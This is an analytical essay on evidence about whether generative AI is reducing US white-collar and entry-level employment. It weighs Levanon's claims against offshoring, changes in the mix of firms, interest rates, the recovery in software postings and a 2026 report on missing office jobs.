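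Offshoring can raise output per worker without any new technology. Suppose a US firm has 1,000 employees and produces $200 million of output after paying its suppliers, or $200,000 per worker. It closes a back office of 100 people and pays a contractor abroad $4 million a year to do the same work. Its output after paying suppliers falls to $196 million, but it now has 900 employees. Output per worker rises 9%, to about $218,000, although everyone is doing the same work in the same way.

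Office work is well suited to offshoring. Munyikwa, Simon and colleagues (2025) reported in *American Companies are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* that companies were sending even well-paid work abroad. Companies that learned to manage remote staff during the pandemic may have found offshoring easier afterward, which would fit a decline that began in late 2022 and continued. Economists would need to know how many of the lost jobs moved abroad to tell how much of the gain offshoring explains.

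A changing mix of firms can also raise average output per worker. Professional and business services includes law firms and consultancies, along with temporary staffing agencies and cleaning and garbage collection companies, which produce much less per worker. If staffing agencies shrink while consultancies hold steady, the average rises even though no firm has become more productive. The output figures suggest something like this happened, since administrative and waste management services shrank by about 2% while professional, scientific and technical services grew by 11%.

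The early start of the decline is evidence against AI as the sole cause, as it is for job postings. Employment in the core peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. In another study of postings, described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Iscenko and Millet (2026) also date the decline to before ChatGPT and think rising interest rates fit the timing better.

The Economic Policy Institute raises a different objection. It finds low hiring across industries, including those that employ few young graduates, and concludes that the cause is a sluggish labor market, not a structural change such as AI. This helps explain why new graduates are struggling. It explains less well why jobs fell in the core and rose elsewhere, because a general drop in hiring should have slowed employment growth everywhere. The job losses in office industries still need a more specific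 explanation, which may or may not be AI.

Levanon anticipated part of this criticism. He wrote that his approach "does not identify a single mechanism" and that he was not attributing the change to AI based on one dataset. He argued that the core is producing more without hiring more, whatever the reason, and this point is sound. His argument that the timing and the industries involved still narrow the plausible explanations is weaker, because the features that expose office work to AI also make it easy to offshore or reorganize, and he did not discuss offshoring or the mix of firms. He told Axios that the core's jobs also "show up at the top of the exposure measures to AI," but this only means that AI could affect them.

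### From a plausible cause to a stated one

Levanon was more definite about AI when he spoke to general audiences. In early 2026 the host of Career Education Report, a podcast by an association of career colleges, asked him why recent graduates were having trouble finding work. He named the glut of graduates and then AI, "which I believe is contributing to that." He repeated his view that AI replaces beginners most easily and again pointed to the fall in entry-level job postings.

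"I wouldn't say we are in a crisis situation yet," Levanon said, but he added that if the trends continued, graduates would face something like a recession even in a growing economy. He advised educators and employers to take AI very seriously. He predicted that within five years probably nobody would write code from scratch by hand, but he expected people would still need to know some coding to work with AI.

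In March, Levanon (2026) dropped the qualifications in a set of slides titled *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*. He listed "AI is starting to eliminate office jobs" among the main features of the labor market and described strong productivity growth as "partly due to AI." Two years earlier, he had written in his slides that generative AI "will eliminate many office jobs," so he now placed in the present what he had predicted for the future. "Starting to" and "partly" are modest words, and slides leave little room for caveats. But a few weeks earlier he had written that the productivity data could not isolate AI's role, and he gave no new evidence in the slides, which were mostly about immigration, education and the supply of workers.

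Guy Berger, his colleague at the institute and co-author of the August 2024 outlook, had been more cautious in December. He told Scheid (2025), a reporter for S&P Global, that AI's effect on entry-level jobs was probably largest in software, where companies had adopted it most. Berger saw "some evidence of this happening" but said it was unclear how much it mattered "in aggregate" or relative to the business cycle.

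Berger spoke before the output figures that Levanon used came out, but they would not have answered his question. The core's output kept growing while its employment fell, which makes an ordinary downturn a less likely explanation. The figures still do not distinguish the effect of AI from that of high interest rates, which can discourage hiring even while sales grow.

In the same article, Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, did not think AI was replacing many jobs yet, but thought companies' huge investments in it "might be displacing hiring." Levanon had raised a similar possibility in April 2024. If the investments are displacing hiring, output per worker could rise before AI takes over anyone's work.

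## From May 2026: displacement, the next recession and the return of software postings

Around May 2026, Levanon argued that generative AI was already displacing workers and that the change was structural, not cyclical. The Substack writer D. B. Long summarized the argument in a reply, *Enabling Technologies Don't Show Up in Aggregate Job Numbers*. Long called Levanon's piece "careful, data-grounded" but did not give any of its figures or list the occupations it covered. Long partly agreed, writing that AI is displacing some jobs and is certainly upending software engineering, though much of the displacement looks like old trends speeding up.

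### Total employment and particular occupations

Long objects that no comparable technology has ever had a visible effect on total employment. In Long's chart of forty years of US employment by broad occupational group, the number of knowledge workers (people in management, professional and related jobs) keeps rising through the arrival of the internet, cloud computing and smartphones. In a second post, *Where's my AI Job Apocalypse?*, Long used the example of the cash machine, as Levanon had in 2024. The number of cash machines in the United States grew from roughly 60,000 in 1985 to more than 300,000 by 2000, and banks moved their tellers into customer service and sales.

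This is a good argument against predictions of mass unemployment, but not against claims about particular occupations, because total employment can grow while some occupations shrink. According to Marginal Revolution's *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), the country had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, although the economy had added more than 19 million jobs. The country also lost nearly half a million secretaries and administrative assistants in about a decade, while the number of managers grew by four million.

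Even a severe job loss in one occupation barely changes total employment. JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data as Washington Scrambles* reports that the number of customer service representatives fell by about 130,000, or 4.8%, in a year. That is less than 0.1% of the 159 million US jobs that Axios counted in June 2026, when the economy was adding 114,000 jobs a month, enough to offset the loss in about five weeks. Researchers at Brookings who looked for economy-wide disruption from AI admitted that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove."

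Long has a point that losses in single occupations do not prove that AI caused them. In the same federal data, the number of broadcast announcers and radio DJs has dropped by roughly 21% since May 2022, but radio stations were cutting announcers long before chatbots existed.

Long's second post describes the number of knowledge workers as flat since March 2025, and Long argued that AI would have had a more decisive effect if it were the main cause of structural displacement. But the number had risen for forty years before that, so its flattening is a significant change, which weakens Long's case. Slower growth of the workforce could explain the change just as well as AI. Long also conceded that growth in other jobs might be masking displacement, so most of what Levanon claimed could still be true.

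### Why job losses might wait for a recession

On May 20 Levanon gave a reason to expect AI's effect on employment to stay modest for now and then grow suddenly. In a short Labor Matters post, *Technology Moves Gradually. Job Losses Often Don’t* (2026), he wrote that some displacement was already happening but the more visible losses would probably come during and after the next recession.

His main evidence is manufacturing. The US lost about 7 million factory jobs between 1979 and 2010, mostly during or soon after the recessions of 1981–82, 2001 and 2008–09. Factory employment was far more stable in the long expansions between them, even though robots, software and offshoring were available the whole time. Office and administrative support followed a similar path, losing more than 2 million jobs in and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and declining much less in between. It never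 returned to its 2000 peak.

Levanon attributed the pattern to how managers make decisions. While sales are growing, a company has good reasons to keep more people than it needs, a practice economists call labor hoarding. Layoffs damage morale and the company's reputation, and departing employees take their knowledge with them. Nobody wants to be the first to announce mass cuts in a good year. A recession supplies "the urgency, the cover, and the permission" for layoffs that technology had already made feasible, and companies use it to move to the staffing they had been planning.

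In August 2025, before Levanon's post, *This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers* (Ma, 2025) had already raised the prospect of a jobless recovery for office workers, in which output returns after a recession but their jobs do not. Ma reported that, for the first time, unemployed people from non-routine cognitive jobs, which involve varied mental work, outnumbered those from non-routine manual jobs. The share of the unemployed who come from cognitive jobs also rises when more of the workforce does mental work, so it is weak evidence that such jobs have become riskier.

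The timing of the factory losses does not prove that companies delayed their cuts. Suppose technology removes 1% of an industry's jobs every year. Growing sales add 1% back in a normal year, and falling sales remove another 4% in a recession. Employment stays flat until the recession, then drops by 5%. All of the net loss falls in the recession, even though technology had the same effect every year and no company delayed its cuts.

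Research on the Great Recession of 2008–09 offers better support. The economist Lisa Kahn summarizes work showing that the recession sped up companies' adoption of technologies that replaced routine labor. This made the skills of workers who had done routine tasks less valuable, and those workers had a harder time recovering. That is close to the mechanism Levanon described, and it involves a change in companies' behavior, not just arithmetic. The research covers routine work in an earlier period, though, and generative AI can also do some work that is not routine.

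Manufacturing is also an awkward precedent because competition from China increased sharply between 2000 and 2006. Factory employment fell by 18% over that period, or about 3 million jobs, and Axios attributes the damage partly to the recession and partly to growing trade with China and advances in offshoring. Some of the factory jobs that vanished after 2001 may therefore have been lost to new competition, not because companies had waited for a recession to use technology they already had.

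Companies are also less reluctant to cut jobs in good times than Levanon's argument requires. Levanon himself had noted that tech layoffs reached historic highs while the economy grew in 2023, and that tech and financial stocks rose as cuts mounted in early 2024. Once several large companies have cut staff and investors have not punished them, other companies should be less afraid to do the same.

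### What would count against the forecast

Levanon gave no date for the recession, so the forecast cannot be proved wrong until one comes. After that, it would be wrong if employment in the office jobs most exposed to AI fell no further than expected from past recessions, or if those jobs came back along with sales. It would also look doubtful if most of the displacement had already happened during the expansion.

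There are some signs of that last possibility. Axios calculated in June that employment in a slightly broader version of Levanon's white-collar core had fallen by an average of 19,000 jobs a month since April 2023, after growing by 49,000 a month in the previous decade. This is a slow decline in a growing economy, unlike the stepwise decline he described in manufacturing. He could reply that the slow decline is only the beginning. Axios guessed something similar, warning that the fall could become "a bloodbath" in a recession.

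A recession would make AI's contribution harder to measure, even if Levanon is right. Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims processors when its business shrinks by 10%. It lays off 25 of them and gives the rest an AI tool. The fall in business might account for about 10 of the cuts, and AI for the other 15. But the insurer might also have been overstaffed, or have sent some of the work abroad, and it would probably blame the recession for all 25 layoffs. Three years later, business is back to normal and the insurer has rehired only five people. Most of the jobs are clearly not coming back, but it is still unclear why.

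Comparing jobs with high and low AI exposure would not reliably separate AI's effect from the recession's. The comparison works only if employment in the two groups would have changed similarly without AI, and a recession hits some industries much harder than others. If high interest rates caused the recession, for example, finance and tech would suffer early, and both are highly exposed to AI. Researchers would do better to compare similar companies that lost similar amounts of business but had adopted AI to different degrees before the recession, which would require company-level records of AI use from that earlier period.

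### Software postings recover

By the time Levanon was writing about future job losses, employers had started advertising more software jobs again. Indeed Hiring Lab found that US software postings rose almost 15% between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings of all kinds fell 7%. Software postings rose about 24% relative to postings overall (1.15 / 0.93). They were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, having closed only about a quarter of the February 2025 gap.

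Indeed's economists started their count at the launch of Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes and edits software with little supervision. They called the timing "a coincidence that cannot be ignored," but acknowledged that many other things were influencing the market. The launch probably did not change hiring immediately. In an earlier Indeed count, tech postings as a whole were still 36% below their pre-pandemic level in July 2025, so most of the recovery seems to have come after that.

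The change went beyond software. Between May 2022 and May 2026, postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but over the last of those four years, those occupations generally recovered most strongly. The economists wrote that the relationship appears to be changing "from job destruction to job creation."

That conclusion goes too far. Occupations where postings fell furthest often rebound most, whatever caused the fall. If companies over-hired programmers in 2021 and 2022 and have now worked off the surplus, they would start advertising again, and occupations highly exposed to AI would lead the recovery because they had led the decline. Indeed's comparison does not control for other differences between occupations, so it cannot separate this kind of rebound from an effect of AI. The recovery supports the over-hiring explanation at least as much, which had been hard to reconcile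 with such a long freeze.

The recovery in software postings is evidence against the simplest version of the AI explanation, in which AI writes code, so companies need fewer people to write it. AI tools became much better at programming in 2025 and 2026, and companies used them more. If replacement were the dominant effect, software postings should have kept falling and done worse than the rest of the market, but neither happened. Levanon's argument that employers avoid hiring because they expect AI to take over soon is also harder to defend for software, because postings recovered even though employers had more reason than ever by 2026 to expect it.

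The version in the July 2025 report fits the evidence better. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the rise in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, which is roughly what we would expect if AI does beginners' tasks and makes experienced people more useful. Similarly, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found in payroll records that employment was flat or rising, particularly among experienced workers, in occupations where people use AI more to assist with their work than to replace it.

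Senior roles' 71% share of the increase in software postings does not mean that other postings fell. Suppose there were 100 software postings in May 2025, half of them senior, and the total grew to 114. Senior postings would have risen from 50 to about 60, or 20%, and all the others from 50 to about 54, or 8%. If senior roles had already made up 71% of postings at the start, both groups would have grown at the same rate. But jobs below senior level include those for people with several years of experience, so postings for true beginners could have fallen even if the group as a whole grew.

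Much of the new demand is also for people who work on or with AI. Jobs with AI in the title, some of which are also senior roles, accounted for 37% of the rise. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 47% of software postings on Indeed in April 2026 mentioned AI. Titles are a better guide to this demand, since an ad may mention AI only because the company uses it. Some engineers are hired to build AI products because of the investment boom, and others are hired because higher productivity from AI has made software cheaper to produce. Demand for engineers to build AI products could disappear if investment slows.

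In 2024, Levanon expected companies to hire again once lower prices had attracted more customers, a cycle he thought might take a decade or more. If cheaper software is behind the new postings, the rehiring has come much sooner than that. His May post came out before Indeed's analysis and did not discuss software jobs. In it, he expected companies to hold back from large cuts while the economy grows, so the recovery in software postings is compatible with his forecast but does little to test it.

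### Fewer Rungs, New Bridges

The *In the news* page of Levanon's Burning Glass Institute lists an October Business Insider story, "One chart shows white-collar biz is thriving even as jobs dry up," whose headline matches the argument Levanon made early in the year. In September, Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, described an institute analysis in which the unemployment gap between people with and without college degrees had narrowed. Levanon and the institute had pointed out the same narrowing in July 2025.

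In November the institute published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. In Axios, Irwin and Brown attributed the report to researchers at the two organizations and did not mention Levanon. According to the report, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers estimated that about 31.9 million people in the country have white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 path.

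The estimate depends heavily on the choice of years. The February figure of 2.3 million, based on growth from 2010 to 2019, is 800,000 higher, a difference larger than the number of jobs employers actually cut. The two calculations may also differ in other ways.

The researchers cautioned that AI may not fully explain the missing jobs, and named higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as other possible causes. If companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, correcting that should return employment to its earlier path, not leave it 1.5 million below, unless companies cut too deeply or the path was too steep. Higher interest rates, however, can hold employment below its trend for as long as credit stays expensive.

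"The missing workers aren't being laid off," the researchers wrote. Employers are not hiring them. This fits Levanon's 2024 prediction that companies would shrink mostly by not replacing people who leave. It also fits the first half of his recession argument, that companies avoid open cuts while business is good. But the shortfall is calculated from a trend, so it doesn't show who would have had these jobs.

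The report's evidence on beginners is weaker than that in *No Country for Young Grads*. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while the share in the broader economy hardly changed. If entry-level jobs had averaged 30% of postings in one of these industries, the share would now be between 27.6% and 29.1%. In the 2025 report, the junior share in software fell by about a third, from 43% to 28%. Some of the contrast comes from the baseline, since the new average already includes several weak years for beginners. It also includes the boom of 2021 and early 2022, and a return to normal experience requirements after the boom would lower the share even without AI.

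The report's subtitle, as given on the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page, is worded less cautiously than the researchers' remarks about other causes. It begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers," which presents AI as the established cause. The second half is more hopeful, referring to AI opening new routes between jobs.

Office hiring had picked up shortly before the report came out. According to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026), professional and business services added about 70,000 of the economy's 165,000 new jobs in October. Andrew Flowers, chief economist of the recruitment technology firm Appcast, called it "a real reversal" after years of white-collar losses. Ten months of similar gains would make up for the entire decline since April 2023, but this was a single month, and revisions to this industry's figures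 can be large. The bureau had earlier lowered its count for December 2025 by twice October's gain.

Bill Driscoll of the staffing firm Robert Half told Marketplace that companies that had thought they might replace people with AI increasingly want people who can work with it. Robert Half earns money by finding staff for such companies, so Driscoll has an interest in saying this. If he is right, some of the earlier weakness in hiring came from employers' expectations of AI, as Levanon had suggested, and employers are now revising them. Most of the new roles Driscoll described were mid-level or above, though he said entry-level hiring was "loosening up a bit" too.
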